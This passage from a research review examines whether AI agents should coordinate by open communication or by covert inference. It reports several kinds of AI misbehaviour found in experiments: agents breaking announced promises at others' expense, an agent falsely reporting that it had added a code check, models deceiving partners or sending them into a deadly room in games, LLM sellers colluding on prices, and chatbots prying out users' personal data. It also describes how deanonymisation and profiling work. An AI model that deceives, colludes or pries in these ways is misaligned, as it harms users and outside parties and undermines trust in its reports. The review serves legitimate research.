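Working together on software requires partners to follow each other's plans for much longer. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible but often required changes to the same code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. A pair succeeded only if its changes could be merged and both features passed their tests.

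In results published in January 2026, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks. A single agent building both features succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may coordinate better.

The comparison with a single agent shows how much worse agents do when they divide the work. To test whether talk reduces this loss, Khatua and colleagues compared pairs that could send messages with pairs that couldn't. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for most of the models but made no significant difference to success, although agents used up to a fifth of their steps on communication.

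This seems to be because agents talked about where they would edit and neglected what the code had to do. When an agent stated a plan in its first message, conflicts occurred in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% when it didn't. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names. In one failed task, two agents divided up the lines perfectly and their changes merged cleanly, but the code didn't work because they had never discussed which values it should use.

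Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failures to find the causes. They attributed 42% to wrong expectations, meaning that one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. They attributed another 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner couldn't see that agent's copy of the code, so it couldn't find out in time.

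Both sides of the dispute over open communication can use these figures. A critic can point out that the largest group of failures occurred after clear communication, because the listener had a poor model of its partner. More talk would not have helped an agent that ignored what it had already heard. An advocate can answer that these agents needed only to act on plans their partners had openly stated, and that practice at reading unspoken intentions may not teach this.

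The advocate seems to have the stronger case here, since in all three groups the problem lay in how agents exchanged messages, used them or kept to them. But encouraging more messages is not enough. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste in the relevant code or agree on exactly where their changes will connect, so that a partner can check a claim. Their messages would then be somewhat less like cheap talk and more like verifiable disclosure.

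### Breaking a promise that someone else wrote

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether models do what they have announced. They reported that nine models departed from the announced action in an average of 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 56.6% and GPT-5 at 63.9%.

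The researchers assigned these announcements to the models so that every model would face the same choices. In a prompt, they told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice. The rules included an instruction to maximise its final payout. The researchers tested every possible combination of announcements in six games.

Some of those combinations contain promises that no sensible player would make or keep. In one game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice their own effort. If a model has "announced" 5 and another player has announced 0, keeping the promise gives the model −10. Switching to 0 gives it 0 and doesn't change the others' payoffs. In another game, three players each have 5 tokens and can contribute them to a pool, which grows by half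 and is shared equally. If a model has announced that it will contribute all its tokens but keeps them, it gains 2.5 and each of the others loses 2.5. Both departures count towards the 56.6%, but only the second looks like betrayal.

Shi and colleagues therefore sorted departures from declared intentions by whom they would help, assuming that everyone else kept their word. For each kind, they measured how often models departed from their declared intentions when they had the opportunity.

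| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|
| Helps the model and doesn't harm the group | 72.9% |
| Helps the model and harms the group | 38.4% |
| Doesn't help the model but helps the group | 27.7% |
| Helps neither | 19.3% |

The second row, the most worrying, shows that models often broke a promise at others' expense, though about half as often as when nobody else lost. Most of the models usually gave no sign in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. They seemed to calculate the best move without considering what they had announced, much as some of the negotiating models forgot their agreements.

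Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks assigned promises would probably break its own too. Vanberg's result gives reason to doubt this, since people feel more bound by a promise they made themselves than by one someone else made to their new partner. Charness likewise found that messages worked far better when senders wrote them before choosing an action. Whether models resemble people in this respect is an open question. The experiment by Shi and colleagues does show that the models tested gave little weight to an assigned promise when they were told to maximise their payoff and faced no penalty for breaking it.

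### Agreements in a game with one winner

In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), players make their own agreements in a war game based on *Risk*. Four players fight over a map, and the first to complete a secret objective wins. A player can open a private conversation with another once per turn, and nothing enforces what they agree. In 82 games, each with one human and three AI opponents, the humans kept 65.4% of their agreements. A mixed group of models playing from the same starting positions kept 70.2%, not a statistically significant difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, significantly more than the humans.

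These models kept most of their promises, unlike those that Shi and colleagues tested, but the games differ too much for a direct comparison. In a long game, a player who breaks an agreement may need the same partner again a few turns later. Models told to deal with only one opponent kept 77.0% of their agreements, compared with 70.6% without that instruction. This fits the view that continuing relationships make promises more reliable, though the instruction may also have had other effects.

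A player can keep an agreement without being honest, for example by hiding its objective from an ally but still refraining from attacking, as agreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a more reliable partner than the mixed group, but judging by the models' private reasoning, it sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the mixed group.

Barring a model from negotiating cut its win rate from 22.2% to 12.3%. Only one player can win, so the advantage of negotiating came at the expense of the others. Telling a model to deceive when necessary raised its win rate to 32.7%, even though it still kept 62.2% of its agreements. Its opponents could have protected themselves by ignoring its messages, but the models in this game closed a deal in about 94% of negotiations, while humans walked away more often.

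### Messages that steady a player

A single sentence sent before each move can change how models play. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (September 2026) tested four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in four games of ten rounds each, ranging from the Prisoner's Dilemma to a game with hardly any conflict. Players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round, depending on the game, on a scale from 0 to 5.

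Mutual cooperation also became 26 to 30 percentage points more common. Consistent behaviour alone wouldn't show cooperation, because a player can be consistently selfish. Consistent partners are easier to predict, so talk may help even an observer who learns only from behaviour.

Part of the improvement came from messages making two of the models, Qwen and Granite, switch actions less often. Without messages, both alternated almost mechanically, and Qwen changed its action at every opportunity in 91.5% of its games. In a follow-up test along fixed histories, a partner's real message reduced Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points, but unrelated text reduced it by 7.4, so some of the effect had little to do with learning the partner's intentions. Messages made play less steady in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, all with a social or team theme. The main measure was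 whether players repeated their actions, not whether they did what their messages said, and larger models may behave differently.

### Advisers who say too much

Models may be more forthcoming about facts than reliable about their own future actions. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested this by having models play Crawford and Sobel's biased consultant. Each model reported a number between 0 and 1 to a receiver and did best if the receiver chose a slightly higher number. The study first appeared in June 2026, and a later version added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

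With a bias of 0.12, such an adviser can credibly say no more than "low" or "high". The models instead gave a precise figure, usually the true number plus their bias. On a scale from 0 (the messages reveal nothing) to 1 (they reveal everything), the models' messages averaged between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on the bias, while the most informative equilibrium would score between 0.18 and 0.53. Telling the models to be honest or to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

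Such advice is informative but not quite honest. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, but one who believes the figure chooses what the adviser wants. With a bias of 0.12, he loses 0.0144, far less than the 0.083 he would expect to lose without advice. He therefore gains from listening, though he would not if the bias were large enough.

The newer models could be vague, so inability doesn't explain why they revealed so much. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory allows, the four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the older models hardly ever did. But vagueness would have increased the adviser's loss, because the researchers assumed a receiver who had learned from many past messages how to interpret new ones. Such a receiver corrects for the exaggeration, so an adviser with a bias of 0.12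 has a loss of 0.0144, compared with an average of 0.050 if it had said only "low" or "high". Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore say that their results don't show what models would do where vagueness benefits the adviser.

### Teams in which nobody takes charge

Agents can share a goal, talk freely and still do worse than one agent alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in November 2026 with five Anthropic models, the most capable being a preview version of Mythos. In one task, a manager and eight programmers built a system to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test group had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000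 each while discharging everyone else at $500 would already cost $1,445 per patient.

A single agent usually gave more weight to catching sepsis than a team did. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team, and with Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower. The gap was much smaller for two less capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

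Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The following are estimates across all five models for the sepsis task.

| Change to the team | Increase in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all members | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 points |
| One programmer responsible for safety | 26.4 points |
| Specification and responsible programmer | 31.8 points |

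The chat helped the two most capable models somewhat, but not reliably across models and tasks. A published specification alone also gave only modest and uneven help. The most reliable change combined the specification with a programmer who had the authority to fix safety problems anywhere in the system.

Records of the sepsis task suggest why. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished system. They were also less likely to repair a danger they had found, because it lay outside their part of the job. The specification barely changed this, and seems to have worked mainly by making each programmer more cautious. Giving one agent responsibility for the whole system made testing and repair more common, which accounted for about three quarters of the benefit.

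Nobody in these teams had a secret aim, so better covert inference would have helped little. The manager could solve much of the problem with a message, but the message mattered most because it gave someone a job and the power to do it. Dafoe and colleagues would count a rule that does this as an institution, so these results are better evidence for designing roles and responsibilities than for improving conversation.

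## What each route contributes to manipulation, exposure and collusion

Srinivasan and colleagues' teams endangered simulated patients through neglect. People and agents can also do harm on purpose, by using what they know about someone against her or by cooperating at an outsider's expense. Advocates of open communication expect it to be less dangerous than covert inference, because a person can decline to answer a question or ignore a message. Experiments support this in some cases, but in others communication does as much harm as covert inference, or more.

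### What ordinary writing gives away

A forum user complained about always getting stuck at an intersection while waiting to make a hook turn. GPT-4 inferred that the user came from Melbourne, where such turns are common. Staab, Vero and colleagues used this example in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) to introduce a test of nine language models on 520 Reddit profiles. The researchers read the profiles themselves and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, including age, income and location. GPT-4 gave the same answer as the researchers 85.5% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost.

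That figure covers only the 1,066 attributes, of a possible 4,160, about which the human readers were fairly sure, so the average profile revealed about two of the eight attributes. It also measures agreement with the readers' judgments rather than with the users' own answers. Still, hiding the clues was difficult. After a commercial tool removed place names and similar details, GPT-4 got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

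Combining weak clues can also make inference more accurate. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that a model guesses a forum user's politics substantially better when it combines its guesses from many posts. If a guess from a single post were right 60% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 posts would be right about 85% of the time. The errors tend to be similar across one person's posts, so the real gain would be smaller. But someone who checks each post before publishing it and finds nothing revealing may still reveal a good deal over a year.

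A profile becomes more dangerous when it can be traced to a name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web access a description based on each user's writing. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave up on most of the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts openly are probably easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous.

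The agent also worked on interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted and published, in which scientists told an AI interviewer how they used AI in their research. The agent used what 33 scientists had openly said about their past research to covertly infer who they were. It seems to have identified nine of them, though the researchers could not fully verify the matches.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that takes a person's name and employer or university and assembles a profile from public sources. Over 90% of the facts it reported were accurate, and each profile took less than ten minutes and cost under $3. They also describe how scattered posts can reveal a name. A student shares a conference acceptance email with the personal details blacked out, and mentions that it is for their first paper. In another post, the student praises the food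 near campus, and the platform displays the student's city. If the city has only one university, the conference's public list of papers may be enough to identify the student.

Much of this information comes from other people. For instance, a university newsletter announces a student's scholarship, and the university has no reason to take the page down years later. An observer can therefore find information about someone who never posts anything.

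People don't always mind such inferences. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. The users were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable. They were much less willing to let advertisers and outside apps use the inferences than to let the company running the chatbot do so. The group was small and had agreed to share their chat histories, so other people may be less relaxed. Still, the results suggest that the harm depends heavily on who makes the inference and what they do with it.

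### Chatbots that ask for too much

An agent that can ask questions doesn't have to rely on the traces people leave. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that secretly tried to learn where its users lived and their age and sex. The chatbot was right 59.2% of the time, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal this information.

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on 502 people. Each person talked to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three open models with four sets of instructions. The researchers at first told participants only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot, and afterwards counted the personal details in each conversation.

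| Chatbot's instructions | Personal information obtained | How people reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Just chat | Almost none | Seldom reported giving false details |
| Ask for personal information at every turn | The most | Showed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations |
| Help with the request, then ask | About as much | Showed discomfort in 19% of conversations |
| Help, sympathise and share stories, then ask | Less than the two blunter versions, but much more than the ordinary chatbot | Trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot |

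Over 90% of the people who talked to a prying chatbot disclosed personal information. Only 24% of people shared any through a form that offered a more personalised chat in return. One system prompt was enough to turn an ordinary model into a prying one. The largest of the three models obtained the most information, and people noticed that it asked for a lot but did not consider it riskier than the others.

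The freedom to refuse protected some people. One participant answered "Neither city nor region" when a blunt chatbot asked for contact information. Others gave an age range or invented a name. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants gave false details, either by comparing conversations with participants' records or by noticing details that were obviously invented. Of these, 33 had talked to one of the two blunter chatbots and only four to the sympathetic one. The sympathetic chatbot obtained fewer details, but they were probably more reliable.

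A question is much harder to refuse when it looks like concern than when it looks intrusive. The sympathetic chatbot asked its questions openly but did not disclose their purpose, so it was questioning people under a pretext on a large scale. Street's *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) had warned that models that understand people's feelings might make them feel safe enough to disclose too much. Zhan and colleagues' results fit that warning, although participants may also have been more forthcoming because they knew they were in a study.

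Covert inference is still worse for people who want to keep a secret, because they can't refuse what they don't notice. But research that makes agents better at drawing people out would also create risks, because agents could then obtain details that people have never written down, and arouse less suspicion in the process.

### Does a persuader gain from knowing its target?

Someone who has learned a person's age, politics and worries might use them to change that person's mind. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people took part in short online debates about topics such as school uniforms, each against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers estimated how much each kind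 of opponent changed the odds that people would agree more with the other side after the debate.

| Opponent | Change in odds, compared with a human who had no personal data |
|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% (not statistically significant) |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% (not statistically significant) |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% |

The result in the last row made the study well known, but it combines the effect of giving GPT-4 personal data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the first effect. The original article reported that this difference was significant, but in an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues explained that they had made a calculation error. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so they may have helped GPT-4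 a great deal or hardly at all.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a small effect. It had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The study gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included demographics and party affiliation.

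| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing the reply that a trained model rated most persuasive (open models) | 2.32 |
| Conversation instead of a fixed written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

No method of personalisation added more than one point to the models' persuasiveness. The models gained far more from talking with people, making many claims that sounded like evidence, and selecting their most persuasive replies. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Participants could have left after two exchanges without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven.

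On this evidence, manipulation depends more on skilled talk than on secretly knowing things about the target in advance. But the experiment doesn't measure the full value of understanding a listener, because models without the personal information could still adjust their arguments to her replies. Knowing something about her in advance added 0.43 points, and part of the 2.94 points may come from what the model learned about her as they talked. The personal information also came from a survey, so the experiment doesn't show what a persuader could do with facts that participants were trying to hide.

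### Profiles that help and profiles that backfire

Later studies have not settled how much a profile adds. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared appeals for donations. Messages personalised for the reader raised more money than generic ones in only one of its two studies, while messages personalised for the wrong kind of reader consistently did worse. A persuader who relies on inference therefore takes a risk. For example, if a message that fits its reader raises 2 euros more than a generic one, and a message that doesn't fit raises 3 euros less, profiling raises more money only if the profile is right more than 60% of the time.

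In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), one language model inferred a client's profile and another used it to persuade the client. The profiles raised persuasion scores by 6.4% or 9.1%, depending on which model did the profiling. A profiler that was less accurate at reconstructing clients could still help, apparently because it picked out what mattered for the conversation. But a language model gave the scores, and it may overrate arguments that look well tailored.

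The most striking evidence for silent modelling comes from an experiment with only 24 people. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) had them argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that could measure their heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations, the chatbot received these measurements and was told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Before people knew the chatbot was using their measurements, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had them and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the whole study, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

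The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% when it lacked the measurements. It may have been more persuasive because it asserted more, whether or not it inferred people's feelings correctly. The instruction to adapt could also explain some of the effect, since the chatbot received it only when it had the measurements.

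Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensing. The chatbot's advantage in the ratings then fell from 1.42 points to 0.33. This drop may support openness, but fatigue or practice might also explain it, because participants always learned about the sensing at the same stage. There was also no clear evidence that the effect on people's opinions had changed. People may judge a persuader more harshly once they know its methods and still move towards its view.

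### Persuading without understanding

A persuader can mislead someone while telling her only true things. Suppose a voter is choosing between three policies, A, B and C. From what she knows, A and B are worth 0 to her and C is worth 1. She doesn't know that A has an advantage worth 2 to her, or that B has one worth 3. With full information she would choose B. A persuader who wants A can get her to choose it by telling her about A's advantage but not B's.

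To pick the right fact, the persuader has to know what the target values and already knows. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, on more complicated games of this kind. In the first experiment, the target was a program that changed its choice only when it learned relevant facts. It answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked.

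When o3 could see what the program knew and valued, it did very well, but when it had to find out by asking or inferring, it did no better than chance. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions. However, o3 was better than human persuaders at influencing people, and the advantage was clear when it could see what they knew and valued. Moore and colleagues suggest that people responded to rhetoric that had no effect on the program.

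Manipulation is hard to contain by holding back research on covert inference, because a model can be bad at working out what someone thinks and still be good at changing their mind. Newer models may also plan their questions better than o3 did. If so, skill at asking would add to the danger, since the target in this experiment was willing to answer.

### Whether theory of mind helps the defender more

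Some people expect better theory of mind to protect potential victims more than it helps attackers. Deceiving someone is arguably harder than recognising hostile intent, because a deceiver has to keep a false story consistent and adapt it as the victim responds, while a potential victim only has to notice a suspicious pattern. If they are right, making all agents better at inferring intentions would make the world safer, even if some of them used the skill to attack.

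The argument leaves out how rare attackers are and how often they can try. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 approaches are hostile, and an agent recognises 90% of those but also suspects 5% of the honest ones. It will suspect 90 attackers and 495 honest partners. If it refuses to deal with any of them, it loses more than five chances to cooperate for each attack it prevents. An attacker who approaches 20 such agents has an 88% chance of fooling at least one, if their mistakes are independent. The agents could improve their chances by warning one another, which would take open communication as well as inference.

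Experiments with language models give the argument little support so far. *WOLF* (2025) summarises several earlier studies in which models lied convincingly but were poor at noticing others' lies. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), models played Mafia, a party game in which a secret minority tries to avoid discovery. The models in the minority were consistently harder to detect than human players in the same role.

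Training may improve the detection of deception. *AVCORP* (2026) provides statements labeled with the deceptive tactics they use, along with reasoning about what each party believes. It is meant to train detectors, but a description of how a lie deceives its listener could presumably also teach a model to lie.

*Four Bridges* (2026) tested models in a game where one agent knows which room is deadly and the others don't. Models used this knowledge very differently. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 deceived the others in every run in which they had it, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in only 6%. The two Claude models mostly proposed the deadly room to another agent. Grok 4.6 mostly kept quiet about the danger or endorsed a plan that sent another agent into it. Control over disclosure protects people with harmless secrets, but in this game it helped deceptive agents harm the others.

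Some of the uninformed agents also voiced scepticism about honest warnings. This is a drawback of greater suspicion, since an agent that expects to be deceived may ignore someone who is trying to save it.

The proper test would be to improve theory of mind equally on both sides and measure who gains, but none of these studies did that. The claim that defenders benefit more is a reasonable hypothesis, but most results so far suggest the opposite.

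### Sellers with and without a message channel

In manipulation, one party to a conversation harms the other, whereas collusion may benefit everyone in the conversation while harming someone outside it. Good communication was plainly desirable when Yao and colleagues' models divided up wood and stone, but two sellers need much the same skills to divide up customers or agree on a price.

Suppose two petrol stations serve 100 drivers a day, who all buy from the cheaper one and split evenly if the prices are equal. Each station can aim for a profit of 4 or 6 euros per driver.

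| | Station B charges the low price | Station B charges the high price |
|---|---|---|
| Station A charges the low price | 200, 200 | 400, 0 |
| Station A charges the high price | 0, 400 | 300, 300 |

On a single day, each station earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does. But they compete every day. If A undercuts B, it gains 100 euros that day. If B then charges the low price too, A earns 100 euros less each day than if it had kept colluding, so two days of retaliation make undercutting a net loss.

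The stations still have to reach the high price. They could agree by phone to switch at the same time. Without a call, A could raise its price and wait. If B follows the next day, A loses 200 euros and recovers it in two days. If prices could change only once a month, the same attempt would cost A about 6,000 euros and take two months to recover. Talk should therefore help sellers most when prices change slowly or are hard to see, and least when software can detect and respond to every change.

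In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues had language models act as sellers in a simulated market where both buyers and sellers posted prices. The sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages. The choice of model and pressure from authority figures also affected their tendency to collude.

Sellers can also collude without exchanging messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they had no way to communicate. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and the two gradually returned to the high price. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later found that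 language models can also arrive at high prices without communicating, and that small changes in their instructions considerably affect the prices they set.

The silent programs in the 2020 study didn't need theory of mind either. They learned from past prices which of their own prices were most profitable, without modeling what a rival wanted or believed. Holding back research on inferring mental states would not prevent such collusion.

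The usual protections of open communication, ignoring a message or declining to take part, don't help drivers buying petrol when the messages are between the stations. Drivers might still benefit from the record those messages leave, because an investigator who finds an agreement to raise prices has much better evidence than one who finds only that prices rose together. They would lose that benefit if the sellers' agents used private channels or a code that nobody else could read.

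### Who gains, who can refuse and who loses

The cells marked "evidence" below rest on experiments, many of them simulations or small studies. Those marked "argument" rest on reasoning about cases the experiments did not test.

| Harm and route | Who gains | Who can refuse | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure through questions | Whoever runs the chatbot (evidence) | The person it questions, more easily when the questions are blunt (evidence) | That person, and friends she mentions (argument) |
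| Exposure through inference | Anyone with a few dollars and access to public traces (evidence) | Hardly anyone, because other people publish traces too (argument) | People who rely on a pseudonym (argument) |
| Manipulation through skilled talk | The persuader (evidence) | The listener, though most stay longer than they must (evidence) | Listeners who act on false claims (argument) |
| Manipulation with a silent profile | The persuader, by an uncertain amount (mixed evidence) | Nobody who is unaware of the profile (argument) | The target, unless the profile is wrong and the message fails (argument) |
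| Collusion through messages | The sellers (evidence from simulations) | Any of the sellers, but not the buyers (argument) | The buyers (evidence from simulations) |
| Collusion without messages | The sellers (evidence from simulations) | A seller that cuts its price, at the risk of retaliation (evidence from simulations) | The buyers (evidence from simulations) |

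## Can a research programme advance one route without the other?

A funder who wants agents to deal with one another openly could pay for benchmarks that test whether an agent asks when it should and does what it announced, instead of how well it guesses someone's thoughts. It could also fund training rewards for useful questions, or protocols through which agents declare their abilities and plans. It could turn down applications that mainly aim to make agents better at inferring what others think. "Communication" alone is too broad a heading for a grant because it can also cover deception. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of agent properties worth testing puts credibility, persuasiveness and deception in the same group, communication and commitments.

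Some research on overt communication, such as teaching models to interpret hints, would almost certainly improve covert inference too. For questions and declarations, there is some evidence that one route can improve without the other.

### Being able to ask and choosing to ask

*Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's description of research it would like to fund, distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). An agent may be able to deceive but rarely do so. The distinction also applies to asking questions. Any recent language model can write a clarifying question, so research that gets it to ask at the right moments may leave its ability to infer unchanged.

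The block-building test by Bila and colleagues shows how far ability and habit can diverge. Each model received 20 instructions from Pia and 20 from Lisa, and 12 of each speaker's instructions left out a colour or a number. The natural guess, that the new stack should match the previous one, was always right for Pia but right only four times in 12 for Lisa. A correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. The model could ask one question per structure, which lost it 5 points but always brought a correct answer.

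Under these rules, a builder should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure of its guess. Asking earns 5 points with either speaker. Guessing earns 10 points with Pia but loses 3.3 on average with Lisa, so a builder that has worked out what each speaker is like should put all its questions to Lisa.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal builder that knows both speakers | 0 | 12 | 100% |
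| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

Gemini and Claude asked nearly all their questions about incomplete instructions, so they could detect missing information, but their questions depended very little on who had left it out. In a separate experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 instead of asking questions. GPT-5.1's ratings for incomplete instructions were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, the largest difference among the three models. Yet when GPT-5.1 could ask Lisa questions, it asked none. It was probably able to ask, because in a pilot where questions carried no penalty, models asked about almost every incomplete instruction.

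People had done a version of the task in which they could type questions but got no answers and were not penalised for asking. Half of them, 40 people, asked at least one question, and this group asked in 37.1% of Lisa's trials and 27.5% of Pia's. The different rules make the totals hard to compare with the models', but people questioned Lisa, the less reliable speaker, more often even though they gained nothing by it. The models hardly questioned her more often than Pia, although they had a reason to.

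Habit may be only part of the problem. When the researchers had the models compare the speakers, the models rated Lisa as leaving out information more often. Both speakers left out information equally often, but Lisa's omissions were harder to fill. A model that misidentifies why a speaker is unreliable may need better inference as well as a greater tendency to ask.

### A habit that comes and goes

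*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 models ask for missing information. It used 500 simulated requests that each lacked something crucial, and another model scored the replies out of 10. A reply lost 4 points, for example, if its questions missed the most important gap. The average score was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored below 10%. The newest models in the study, which included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%.

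This could mean that models learn to ask as they become more capable. Sturgeon and colleagues doubt, with some reason, that such behaviour follows reliably from capability. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 scored 66.9%, well above other models of its time, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the request, even an instruction to act as a helpful assistant. The benchmark also tested whether models decline to become a user's partner or personal adviser. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on this, and Claude 4 models between 12% and 24%. A research programme can apparently change such habits without making a model better at inference, but a developer can undo the change in the next release.

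The benchmark would be a poor training target for open communication, because every request in this part of it needs a question and there is no penalty for asking. A model trained on it might question Pia as often as Lisa. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against optimising for the scores, and note that experienced users may prefer an answer based on sensible assumptions. A better benchmark would penalise each question, as Bila and colleagues did, and include requests that don't need any.

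### Training a model to ask

*Let Me Clarify* (2026) reports that clarifying questions are still scarce in practice despite several training methods. An experiment by M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, shows how much training can help and what happens to silent inference when it does. The researchers started with very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between one and 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. A small model, Qwen3-8B, could then question a simulated user that knew the full description but answered only what it was asked. The reward was the share of missing details that appeared in the model's final description.

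| | Missing details recovered before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| One question for each missing detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

Training made the model much better at finding out by asking but no better at guessing without asking. The reward design probably contributed to this difference. The researchers compared 32 attempts at the same request and rewarded those that recovered more than the average. Most attempts included details that were easy to guess from the request, so guessing them brought little advantage. The two skills may not be fully separate, however, because another version of the model, trained with simulated users who could lose patience, recovered 18.2% without asking.

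The benefits carried over to people. In a study, 76 participants each tried to get the assistant to reproduce a picture and could stop answering its questions at any time. They answered 2.8 questions per round with the trained model, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The questions and answers also brought the image about twice as far towards the target, on an automatic measure of similarity. However, the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer.

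This is the best evidence so far that researchers can advance the open route by itself, but it is narrow. Guessing that a car is red is not much like guessing what someone earns or believes, and nobody checked whether the trained model had become better at profiling people. The model also earns a reward for every detail it recovers, whether or not the user wants to share it. If the missing details were a person's age, address and employer, the same method would train a more skilful version of the prying chatbots that Zhan and colleagues tested. The method separates asking from silent guessing, but to separate helpful questions from intrusive ones, the reward would need a penalty for obtaining what the user would rather keep private.

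Rewards can also teach a model to stop asking questions too early. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) reports a training run in which the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 episodes. By the end of training, it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that called for more. M R and colleagues' model also stopped too soon when it could choose when to stop, which lowered recovery by 7 to 13 percentage points.

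*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes another method, which rewards questions for the information they add. Its simulated user, like M R and colleagues', knows exactly what the right answer is. This setup suits an assistant working for its owner, but it offers no practice in questioning a negotiator who has reasons to mislead.

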